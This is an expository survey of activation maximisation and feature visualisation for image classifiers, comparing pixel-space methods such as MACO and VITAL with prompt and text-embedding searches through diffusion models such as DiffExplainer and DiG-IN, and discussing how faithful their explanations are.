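# Explaining neural networks by optimising prompts and text embeddings

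## Explaining a network by constructing the input it responds to

Researchers use activation maximisation to find out what a chosen part of a neural network responds to. They start from an arbitrary input and alter it in small steps until the part's response stops rising. The final input is evidence of what the part detects. Feature visualisation is the same procedure used to produce pictures for people to look at. Older versions alter the picture itself, pixel by pixel. Newer versions alter a piece of text, or the numbers that represent it inside a model, and an image generator turns the result into pictures. Some of these newer methods end with a written explanation.

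### Classifiers, neurons and activations

The network under study is usually an image classifier, a program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Many classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, including "bee". A classifier computes its scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and outputs a single number, its activation. The activations in the last layer are the class scores, so the "bee" output is also a neuron, one already labelled with a class name.

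The output neuron named "bee" might respond to bees, to flowers, or to both, because photographs of bees often include flowers. Training adjusts the weights so that these photographs get a high bee score, whichever features produce it. A classifier that had learned only flowers would do well on ordinary test photographs but fail on a photograph of a bee on a kitchen table. The insect is called a core feature of the class because it belongs to the object itself, while the flower is called a spurious feature because it only tends to occur with the object.

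One could run a large photo collection through the classifier and look at the pictures that activate the neuron most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces this approach to neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. But a photo collection may lack the most informative image, and a picture that activates the neuron doesn't show which part of it was responsible. The survey gives the example of a bird on a branch, where the neuron could be responding to either. More photos of birds on branches would not settle which. *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal Distill, gives this ambiguity as a main reason for constructing inputs, because construction can separate what causes the activation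 from what only accompanies it.

### The search over images

Activation maximisation states the task as an optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,\phi_j(x) - R(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on that image, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. "Arg max" means the $x$ that makes the expression in brackets largest.

Nobody can try every image, so the search climbs. It starts from random pixels and computes, for every pixel, how much the bracket would rise if that pixel changed slightly. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it:

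$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta \,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,[\,\phi_j(x_k) - R(x_k)\,]$$

with $\eta$ the size of the step. Training a network uses the same calculus, but there the weights move, whereas here the weights stay frozen and the input moves. The climb ends on a peak that is higher than its surroundings, with no guarantee that it is the highest one.

The method hardly works without the penalty $R$. Nguyen and colleagues show an image found by searching without $R$ for one that activates the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The image is fine-grained noise that the network classifies as a bell pepper, though no person would see one in it. We would learn nothing about bees or flowers from a noise image for the bee output. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images.

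The choice of $\phi_j$ also matters. Raising the raw score of one class often raises the scores of similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image built for "hartebeest" will probably excite "impala" as well. A researcher who wants to see what distinguishes the class can instead maximise its probability, which rises only if the class's score rises relative to those of other classes.

### The search over text

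Another way to keep the images natural is to have a second network draw them. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, put a frozen text-to-image model $G$ in front of the classifier and searched over the text:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \,\phi_j(G(t))$$

$G$ learned from real pictures, so it tends to produce only images like them. This tendency, called the generative prior, replaces the penalty $R$.

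Such a generator begins each picture from random noise, so one text yields many different images. If the search keeps the noise fixed, it finds a text that suits that one starting point and little else. Pennisi and colleagues therefore maximise the average over starting points $z$, drawing a fresh one at each step:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \,\mathbb{E}_z\,[\,\phi_j(G(t,z))\,]$$

The result is a text and an unlimited number of pictures generated from it. For a class output, a convenient summary is the activation score, the share of those pictures that the target network assigns to the class.

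### How a diffusion model uses a prompt

The generator in these studies is usually Stable Diffusion, which follows the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It is a diffusion model, meaning that it makes images by removing noise. During training its developers take an image with a caption, add a known amount of random noise, and have a network predict the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

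$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_s, s, \tau(y)) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_s$ the image at noise level $s$, $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess. To make a new picture the trained network starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes some, and repeats. *Step Saver* (2024) gives the default as 50 rounds. All this happens in a compressed version of the image, an array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers that a decoder expands at the end into a colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels, which holds 48 times as many.

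*CharacterFactory* (2024) describes the separate steps that process the prompt. A tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then converts each number into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). A text encoder adjusts each embedding according to the others, so "bee" gets a different vector after "spelling" than after "honey". Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of models that OpenAI trained together on images and captions to give each image and its caption similar vectors. In each denoising round, the network uses cross-attention to add information from the prompt vectors to every region of the unfinished image, in proportions it computes.

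A prompt thus steers the removal of noise but leaves much of the picture unspecified. In an example from *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), adding a mention of Pixar to a prompt for a cute bunny made the animal more cartoonish and vivid but did not change its pose.

Every operation after the table lookup has a derivative, so activation maximisation can calculate how a small change to the embeddings would affect the bee score. The calculation works back from the classifier through the decoder, the denoising rounds and the text encoder to the embeddings. Doing this through fifty rounds takes a lot of computation, and Pennisi and colleagues used a faster variant of the generator that needs fewer than ten.

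### Soft and hard prompts

A search over text can optimise either a soft prompt or a hard prompt. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that can take any values in the continuous embedding space, so they need not match any word. In a hard prompt, every vector must be a row of the lookup table, so a person could type the prompt. CLIP's table has 49,408 rows, according to Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), whose system, *DEXTER*, searches over real words.

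Soft prompts are easier to find than hard prompts because a derivative shows which way to adjust a vector, and the vector can move that way in small steps, whereas a vocabulary has no small step between "bee" and "flower". But Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that people cannot easily read soft prompts, and that soft prompts do not carry over to a model whose embeddings have a different length or arrangement. A hard prompt is ordinary text, so it can go into any model that accepts text.

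In the bee case, a soft prompt might be an embedding that matches no word but makes the generator draw yellow petals with dark specks. A hard prompt would have to use words such as "flower", "daisy" or "bee", which are easy to understand but may lose whatever the specks contributed.

### Features that are not single neurons

So far $\phi_j$ has been one neuron. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, which suggests that single neurons are sometimes the wrong unit to explain. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from only a few active parts at a time. Each part, called a latent, corresponds to a direction in those activations. Researchers hope that each latent represents one idea, so that petals and striped insects, for example, have separate latents. A latent's activation can replace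 $\phi_j$ in any of the formulas above.

### What makes an explanation a good one

A heatmap that marks the pixels behind one photograph's bee score is a local explanation because it concerns only that photograph. A global explanation describes how the network treats the whole class, and activation maximisation aims to provide one. The difference matters in practice for the bee output because heatmaps might cover both the insect and the blossom in many photographs, while a constructed image can leave one of them out.

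An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network actually uses. An explanation can be plausible, or convincing to people, without being faithful. For example, "The bee output responds to striped insects" is highly plausible and may be false. Asking people to rate an explanation measures its plausibility, unless they have some independent way of knowing what the network does. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and observing the score. Carnemolla and colleagues tested their written reports both ways. Participants rated the reports, and in a separate test the researchers added the most prominent cue from each report to the image prompt and found that the classifier's activation rose.

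The bee example is easy to overinterpret. When Pennisi and colleagues ran their search on the bee output of CaffeNet, the pictures showed flowers, and a hard-prompt version run on another classifier returned the phrase "flower cluster". If the pictures contain no bees, flowers are enough to produce a high bee score. Bees could still matter, because a search for a maximum finds one strong stimulus and doesn't rule out others. One could test this by showing the classifier a bee on bare paper, a flower with no bee, and the two together. If the bee and the flower each score high alone, either is enough. If only the pair scores high, the neuron needs both, and a flower-only explanation would be wrong.

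### Four test beds

Checking faithfulness is easier where researchers already know something about what the network relies on, and four datasets recur for that reason.

For each ImageNet class it covers, Salient ImageNet, by Singla and Feizi, lists the five most important neurons in the layer just before the output of one classifier, Robust ResNet-50. Human annotators labelled each neuron core or spurious by looking at heatmaps and optimised images. They labelled all five neurons for "dog sled" spurious. Because the labels are human judgements, a new method that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

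The Waterbirds dataset has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, but a minority of each appear over the other background. Carnemolla and colleagues report that a classifier with ordinary training reaches 97.3% accuracy on average and 62.6% on the group where it is least accurate.

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond. Few of the blond people are men, so hair colour is correlated with sex. Ordinary training on this task gives 94.9% accuracy on average and 47.7% on the worst group.

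FairFace contains over 100,000 faces labelled by age, sex and ethnicity, in balanced numbers across seven demographic groups. Researchers deliberately unbalance it so that they know which association an explanation should identify. Carnemolla and colleagues, for instance, trained a classifier to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, with too many men in the younger class and too many women in the older. This puts the association in the data but does not show that the classifier depends on it. The accuracy gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA are more direct evidence of such dependence in classifiers trained on them.

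### Three places to search, and what is in dispute

The methods differ in what they alter. Some alter pixels, with a penalty to keep the image recognisable. Others alter text embeddings, from which a generator produces the image, and the optimised embeddings form a soft prompt. A third group searches over real words, which can be done without derivatives. In *UNBOX* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a description, guided only by the classifier's score for the resulting image.

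Four questions about these methods remain open:

1. Can a person read an optimised prompt as language? "Flower cluster" looks like a description, but the search chose it for its effect on a score.
2. Does the explanation describe the target network or the generator? A generator that habitually draws bees on flowers could put the flowers there itself.
3. How much detail and control does each search space allow? Pixels can show a texture that has no name, while a phrase can direct the search to shape or to background.
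4. Do the explanations help people? Someone who has seen one should be better at predicting how the classifier will treat the bee on the kitchen table, or at repairing the classifier if it gets that bee wrong.

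## The case for optimising pixels

Optimising pixels involves only one trained network, the one under study. Each change to the image follows the derivative of the chosen activation, so each feature appears because it raised that activation or because a penalty favoured it. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a lawn mower. If an image generated from scratch to activate the "lawn mower" output contains grass, we can be more confident that the network learned to use the grass.

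Pictures can also show things that are hard to name. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet that looks at first like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. Further images suggested that it responds mostly to the texture of the fur, and the photographs that activate it include one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The nearest phrase is probably "dog fur", which leaves out the spoon, while the constructed image shows the texture.

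Both arguments assume that a person can make out what is in the image, and with the earliest methods a person often couldn't.

### Images that excite a network and look like noise

*Feature Visualization* credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing the core idea in 2009. They put hardly any constraint on the image. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to image classifiers and penalised the norm of the image, which discourages extreme pixel values.

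*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) then showed that an image can score highly for a class without resembling it. They used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images for a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The algorithm kept the best image so far for each class, altered one at random, and used the altered copy to replace the image for any class in which it scored higher. When each pixel could mutate independently, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes the algorithm had found an image that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

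In a second version, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. The median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, close to the figure for real photographs, though people would not have recognised the objects. The images still had some features of those objects, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence a little, so the repetition contributed to it.

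These "fooling images" don't refute the causal argument, since the static did cause the response, but a person learns nothing from looking at static. The patterned images are more informative, though mainly to someone who already knows the class name.

Part of the noise may come from layers, found in many classifiers, that slide small filters across the image and skip some positions. When the derivative passes back through such a layer, it comes out stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation but says the full explanation is unknown.

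### Blurring, shifting and searching over frequencies

Blurring the image at every step suppresses the noise directly. It is equivalent to penalising each spatial frequency, with larger penalties for finer detail. This also weakens edges, which are fine detail that many neurons respond to. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, does less damage.

Another method is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. A pattern that excites the neuron only when every pixel is in an exact place then no longer raises the activation reliably, but a recognisable shape still does. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

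The same article describes a change in what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, from broad ones that carry gradual shading to fine ones that carry detail. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts pixels into a list $z$ of these waves, and its inverse converts them back. The search can therefore adjust the waves:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $w$ is a set of fixed weights that boosts the low frequencies and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to resemble each other, so pixels make awkward coordinates for a search, whereas the waves vary more independently. The change leaves every peak of the objective where it was, but it alters which direction counts as steepest and so which peak the climb reaches. Whether it only speeds up the climb or also acts as a constraint is hard to tell, according to the article,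 though with all other constraints off it still seemed to reduce the noise.

These techniques made it possible to survey a whole network. Google's summary of *Feature Visualization* describes how GoogLeNet's layers progress from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

### More than one picture, more than one neuron

A single optimised image can mislead by showing only one of the things that excite a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who wrote *Feature Visualization*, therefore optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing. For each image they computed a table $G$ whose entry $G_{i,j}$ measures how strongly filters $i$ and $j$ in a layer respond at the same places, a common summary of texture. They then added this term to the objective:

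$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the similarity between the tables of images $a$ and $b$ (written out as vectors), so maximising $C$ pushes the images apart. Comparing diverse images corrected the initial reading of the dog-fur neuron. The first image contained eyes and downward curves, but some of the diverse ones had no eyes and one had upward curves, which left the texture as the common element. Pushing the images apart can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

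They also optimised for two neurons together. Adding a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. A dataset might contain no such picture, so only constructing an image can show what excites both neurons. But Nguyen and colleagues found in 2016 that when they simply added two objectives, the neuron that was easier to excite often dominated the image. They added a penalty on the difference between the two activations, and combining "prison" and "candles" then produced a prison at night.

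### Searching a generator's code

The same 2016 work was the first move away from pixels. Nguyen and colleagues took a generator $G$ that two of the team, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had trained earlier to rebuild photographs from the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet. Its input is a list of numbers called a code, and they searched over the code $y$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,[\,\phi_j(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\,]$$

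with $\lambda = 0.005$. They also clipped each number in the code to the range that it takes for real photographs. The search over text embeddings has the same form, with text in place of the code.

The images looked far more like photographs than earlier ones did, but it was unclear which features came from the classifier and which from the generator. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half made of ordinary photographs and half of altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one classifier, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator, used with all three, produced cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred pictures for the altered classes, so it did not impose its own layout, colours and sharpness on everything. The test covers only those properties, though, and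 gives little evidence about whether a generator might add a familiar background such as grass.

The method also produced a finding that the researchers could check. When they used it to generate videos for a network that recognises human activities, successive frames did not join up smoothly. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification hardly changed, which suggests the network was not using the order of events.

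Picture quality fell as the target network's design moved away from CaffeNet's, which was a handicap as networks grew deeper.

### MACO and the return to a single network

By 2023 the frequency method was also failing on those deeper networks. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, built images for all 1,000 ImageNet outputs of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The images had much more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have, an excess they did not see in older networks. A generator would have hidden the problem, but they rejected generators because nobody can then separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's.

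Their method, MACO, splits each wave into a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over real photographs and searches over the phases $\varphi$ alone:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\big[\,\phi_j\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\,\big]$$

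Here $\tau$ is a random crop with a little added noise, the only two transformations still needed. The image cannot fill up with fine static because MACO keeps the fine waves weak. The search also has half as many numbers to adjust. MACO also averages the derivatives over all steps to produce a transparency map, which fades out the parts of the image that the search hardly changed.

Fel and colleagues tested whether other networks could recognise the pictures by running six more classifiers on them. For pictures built from a ResNetV2, those classifiers chose the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the older frequency method. The gains were smaller for a vision transformer.

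Fel and colleagues also found that removing the crop and the noise raised the class score from 5.05 to 11.7 but made the pictures much less like real photographs. FID, a standard distance measure where lower is closer, rose from 208.1 to 324.5. So the pictures that activate the network most strongly are not the best ones for a person. They add that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and MACO does not allow this departure.

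### Matching the statistics of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, give up on maximising the activation. They collect reference images, which are photographs of a class or image patches that strongly excite an inner neuron, and search for an image that produces a similar spread of activations in the network's earlier layers. For each channel (the responses of one filter across the image) they sort the activations from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank with the averaged reference values:

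$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - a_i^{\mathrm{ref}})^2$$

where $n$ is the number of positions. Sorting discards location, so an object may appear anywhere. But an image with twenty dog's ears contains too many high values in the ear channel, and the loss discourages it.

VITAL scored much higher than MACO in tests by Görgün and colleagues. When ResNet-50 classified pictures built for its own classes, it assigned 99.90% of VITAL's and 29.43% of MACO's to the intended class. CLIP, which wasn't used to make the pictures, recognised 66.62% of VITAL's and 12.87% of MACO's, compared with 69.11% of real photographs. These MACO scores look much worse than those of Fel and colleagues, but Görgün and colleagues used different networks and smaller images, so their comparison doesn't show how well MACO works at its best.

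The causal argument for optimising pixels also applies only partly to VITAL. If most photographs of bees contain flowers, an image that matches their statistics will contain flowers, whether or not the bee output depends on them. For inner neurons, Görgün and colleagues address this problem by weighting each activation by a relevance score, a measure of how much it contributed to the target neuron. This removes background that was merely present. Their main results for classes match the reference images without emphasising this step, so a flower in one of those pictures is weaker evidence that the output depends on flowers than a flower in a MACO picture. They also avoid image generators because a generator could introduce its own artefacts.

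### Features inside an image generator

Researchers may also want to explain the diffusion model itself. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and called the method latent visualization by optimization. They optimise the compressed image rather than pixels or text, because backpropagating through the decoder was about ten times slower and added checkerboard noise. They usually maximise the activation of one latent of a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer of the model.

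The method adds four components to the older procedure:

1. A feature may do different things early and late in denoising. The researchers run the model over its training images, find up to three noise levels at which the feature is most often among the strongest, and make a separate picture for each.
2. The model expects a noisy input at those levels. The search therefore mixes fresh noise $\epsilon$ into the compressed image $z$ at each step, in the proportion the model saw in training: $z_{\mathrm{noisy}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$.
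3. The search starts from an image that the same model generates while the researchers artificially amplify the feature, a technique known as steering.
4. Random shifts and frequency filtering carry over from pixel work. Two new penalties keep the compressed image within the range of values that the decoder can handle.

The third component proved essential, since every search that started from random noise ended in noise. The second helped some features and harmed others.

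The most persuasive result is for latent 9984. The training images that activated it shared no object or texture, and the steered images showed no consistent structure. But the optimised images had strokes running from top left to bottom right at every noise level tested, and a second look at the training images showed that they were composed along the same diagonal. The diagonal can't have come from the starting image, which lacked it. Optimising for another latent, 10331, produced human figures at two of three noise levels and plain images resembling the starting image at the third.

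Single channels of the same layer produced much less legible pictures. One produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, even though its activation reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5. Strong activation again did not guarantee a legible picture, and here legibility depended on the choice of unit. The evidence is a small set of examples from one layer of one model, judged by eye.

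### From the picture to a phrase

A common complaint about pixel methods is that they give the user a strange picture and no words. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) addresses this with TEXTER, a system that first constructs the picture and then translates it into words. Unlike the methods above, TEXTER explains one prediction for one photograph.

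TEXTER begins by scoring every neuron in a late layer for its contribution to the predicted class $c$. The score is an integrated gradient:

$$s_j = z_j \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c\left(\tfrac{m}{M}z\right)}{\partial z_j}$$

Here $z$ holds the layer's activations for the photograph, and $F_c$ turns them into the class score. The sum averages the effect of neuron $j$ as the activations rise from zero to their actual values in $M = 100$ steps. TEXTER then uses MACO to build a "concept image" that excites the six highest-scoring neurons together. A linear map, trained beforehand, converts the classifier's features for that image into CLIP's space, where TEXTER compares them with candidate phrases and returns the closest three.

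The candidates come from a list of 130 phrases per class. A language model generates 100 from the class name, and a vision-language model generates the other 30 from the photograph.

Yamauchi and colleagues first checked that the concept images preserve the prediction. ResNet-50 gave 92% of them the same class as the original photograph. This is far better than the 29.43% above for MACO, but here MACO excited six chosen neurons rather than one class output. For a vision transformer the figure was 11%. Replacing its neurons with sparse autoencoder latents raised it to 99%, which fits Szokalski and Modrzejewski's experience that the choice of unit matters as much as the constraint.

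TEXTER's phrases were compared with those from Text-To-Concept, which translates the classifier's features for the whole photograph. For a picture of a television among furniture, Text-To-Concept explained the "TV monitor" prediction with phrases such as "swivel base" and "reclining feature", while TEXTER returned "flat screen" and "tv stand". When a classifier labelled a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER's phrases included "slender antennae", which suggests that the classifier mistook twigs in the background for parts of an insect.

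TEXTER's main scores are weaker evidence than these examples suggest. On ResNet-50, its phrases matched the concept images with a CLIP similarity of 0.2271, against 0.2073 for Text-To-Concept and 0.2050 for phrases drawn at random from the list. But TEXTER generated those concept images and selected its phrases to match them. Text-To-Concept scored higher on the original ImageNet photographs, with 0.3174 against TEXTER's 0.3108.

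A fairer test was to locate the image region each phrase describes, then add it to a blank picture or delete it from the original while tracking the class score. The table gives the average score as regions were added (higher is better) and as they were deleted (lower is better).

| Classifier | Random phrases (in / out) | Text-To-Concept (in / out) | TEXTER (in / out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.4822 / 0.2999 | 0.4810 / 0.3080 | 0.4901 / 0.2797 |
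| DINO ResNet-50 (trained without labels) | 0.5077 / 0.3383 | 0.4977 / 0.3380 | 0.5494 / 0.2880 |
| Vision transformer | 0.3839 / 0.2916 | 0.3896 / 0.2922 | 0.4052 / 0.2699 |

TEXTER leads in every row, by a small margin on ResNet-50 and a larger one on the DINO network. Random phrases come so close partly because most phrases on the list for a class describe the same object. Yamauchi and colleagues also caution that overlapping regions, such as a cat's body and its stripes, make the test insensitive.

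So pixel methods can yield words, but only words that another model has already proposed. If the classifier relies on something that neither language model listed, TEXTER returns the nearest phrase available. It would probably label the texture shared by dog fur and a spoon as "fur", and the user would have to look at the concept image to notice that the phrase is too narrow.

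## The case for optimising text embeddings

A search over text embeddings doesn't need a predefined list of candidate phrases. It can end at any point in the image generator's input space, including points between words, and the generator turns that point into a clean picture. The search can also end far from where it began.

### One learnable token

An early version of this search had a different purpose: making generated pictures more accurate. Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, added a new token to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary and placed it before the class name, as in "A photo of a [token] tiger cat". They generated pictures, ran a classifier on them, and adjusted only the new token's embedding until the classifier recognised the class. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the share of pictures that a bird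 classifier assigned to the intended species rose from 39.7% to 57.9%. The same classifier had guided the search, which inflates the result. Schwartz and colleagues also scored pictures of 179 of the species with a classifier trained on another dataset, and the gain was smaller, from 28.5% to 32.8%.

This procedure can also be used for purposes other than explanation. *IPGO* (2025) describes a similar search that uses learnable embeddings at both ends of a prompt to raise scores for beauty or human preference. The result is evidence about a network only when that network produces the score.

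DiffExplainer, the system that Pennisi and colleagues described in 2024, can run the search without the class name. Pennisi and colleagues published a journal version in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2025. The prompt is a sequence of tokens, some fixed and some learnable. In its smallest form it has one learnable token between the two markers that tell the text encoder where a text starts and ends. A researcher can add fixed words, such as "the shape of", to narrow the search. For a class $c$, DiffExplainer minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability $p_c$ that the classifier gives to that class:

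$$t^* = \arg\min_t \,\mathbb{E}_z\,[\,-\log p_c(G(t,z))\,]$$

For a hidden neuron it maximises the average activation instead. In both cases only the learnable tokens change.

Sampling fresh noise $z$ at every step keeps the token from overfitting to one starting point. If the noise were fixed and contained a faint round blob, optimisation could find a token that turns this blob into a flower but produces nothing recognisable from other noise. With fresh noise, changes to the token that help with most starting points accumulate over many steps, while those that help with only one tend to cancel out.

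Schwartz and colleagues saved memory by passing the derivative back through only the last denoising round. Pennisi and colleagues used a faster generator, a latent consistency model, which is trained to get most of the way from noise to finished picture in one round. It needs so few rounds that they could pass the derivative back through all of them.

### Sorting core features from spurious ones

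DiffExplainer also automates the labelling that human annotators did for Salient ImageNet. For each neuron $i$ among a class's five most important, Pennisi and colleagues searched for a prompt that raised the class probability and the neuron's activation together:

$$t^*_{c,i} = \arg\min_t \,\mathbb{E}_z\,[\,-\log p_c(G(t,z)) - \phi_i(G(t,z))\,]$$

The search included the class because a neuron this late in the network usually contributes to several classes. A search on the neuron alone might produce an example of another class, and the object's absence would then mean little.

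DiffExplainer generated ten pictures from each optimised prompt. One model drew boxes around anything that matched the class name, and a second traced the object's outline inside each box. If the object's average share of the picture was above a threshold, DiffExplainer labelled the neuron core, and otherwise spurious. The reasoning is that a picture with no marmot can get a high marmot score only if something else in it is enough to produce that score. For "marmot", the annotators had labelled two of the five neurons spurious because their heatmaps covered rocky ground. DiffExplainer drew rocks for those two neurons and marmots for the other three.

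Pennisi and colleagues compared the labels on 90 classes, with 15 classes for each possible number of spurious neurons among a class's five, from none to all five. For animals, agreement with the annotators was above 80% when the five neurons were all core or all spurious. It was also high for inanimate objects. Agreement fell to about 50% in classes with a mixture of core and spurious neurons.

That last figure is close to chance. The way Pennisi and colleagues chose the classes means that exactly 150 of the 300 neurons in the 60 mixed classes are labelled "spurious", and tossing a coin for each neuron would also give about 50% agreement. Mixed classes are also the only ones in which the method has to tell a class's neurons apart, because elsewhere one verdict for the whole class gets all five right. The high figures for the other classes may therefore show mainly that DiffExplainer can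 recognise a class that depends on its surroundings. The class term, which is the same in all five searches, could produce this pattern if it determined most of what appears in the picture.

Pennisi and colleagues blame the annotations. The annotators relied on heatmaps, which often cover several things at once, and on distorted optimised images, so they could easily have mislabelled some neurons. This is plausible, but Pennisi and colleagues did not test it. Their user study asked people how well each method's images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs, and such a resemblance isn't evidence that a label based on the highlighted part was wrong. A proper test would add or remove the disputed feature in a photograph and measure the change in the class score.

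The threshold could also be the problem. A neuron that responds to fur or an ear is a core neuron, but a segmentation model may not recognise a marmot in a close-up of fur.

### Why the bee disappears

The main argument for DiffExplainer comes from comparing it with the generator that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016. For CaffeNet's "bee" output, the older method generates images of bees, whereas DiffExplainer's embedding moves closer to "flower". For "dog sled", DiffExplainer generates dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole" it generates the American flag. For Robust ResNet-50's "padlock" output, the pictures show a wood pattern and no padlock.

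Pennisi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each generator learned. The older one learned to reproduce photographs like those used to train the classifier, where bees and flowers appear together. They argue that it can only return typical examples, which hide the bias. The text-to-image model learned from a much wider range of pictures and can generate a flower without a bee as easily as with one.

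The argument is right that if the bee is always in the picture, nobody can tell whether the classifier needs it. But the comparison covers only a few classes, and the generators differ in more than their training data. The older one works from CaffeNet's own activations, limited to the range that real photographs produce, which could also keep the search close to ordinary bees. The wording of the prompt also matters, since Schwartz and colleagues ran a very similar search with the class name left in the prompt and got more accurate objects.

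The two results are also compatible, because each search may simply have climbed the peak nearest to its start.

Pennisi and colleagues report a problem of this kind. Depending on the random seed, their search sometimes gets stuck in a poor solution and produces unclear images. Drawing fresh noise makes one prompt work for many pictures, but it doesn't fix this problem, because the search for that prompt still depends on its starting point. Someone auditing the classifier would want to know how many of, say, twenty runs produced flowers, and what the other runs produced.

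### DiG-IN and the rest of the generator's inputs

DiffExplainer looks for an embedding that works from any starting noise. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, dropped that requirement and optimised one picture at a time, which let them adjust everything that goes into Stable Diffusion. They used a sampler that adds no randomness of its own, so the picture depends only on the starting noise $z_T$, the encoded prompt $C$ and the encoding $\varnothing$ of an empty prompt. The empty prompt plays a part because the generator predicts the noise twice in each round, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

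$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,C) + w\,[\,\epsilon(z_t,C)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\,]$$

Augustin and colleagues let $C$ and $\varnothing$ take different values in every round:

$$\max_{z_T,\,C_1,\dots,C_T,\,\varnothing_1,\dots,\varnothing_T} \; -L\big(G(z_T,\,C_1,\dots,C_T,\,\varnothing_1,\dots,\varnothing_T)\big)$$

where $L$ is any loss that they can compute from the picture. They fitted 20 to 25 rounds into memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. To keep the search from finding patterns that fool a classifier without changing what a person sees, they averaged the loss over 16 random crops with a little noise, a precaution familiar from pixel methods.

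One use is to find images on which two classifiers disagree. The search starts from "a photograph of a" plus the class name and maximises classifier $f$'s probability for the class minus classifier $g$'s. Maximising $f$'s probability alone tends to produce a typical example of the class. Subtracting $g$'s favours images on which only $f$ is confident, which include many of $f$'s mistakes.

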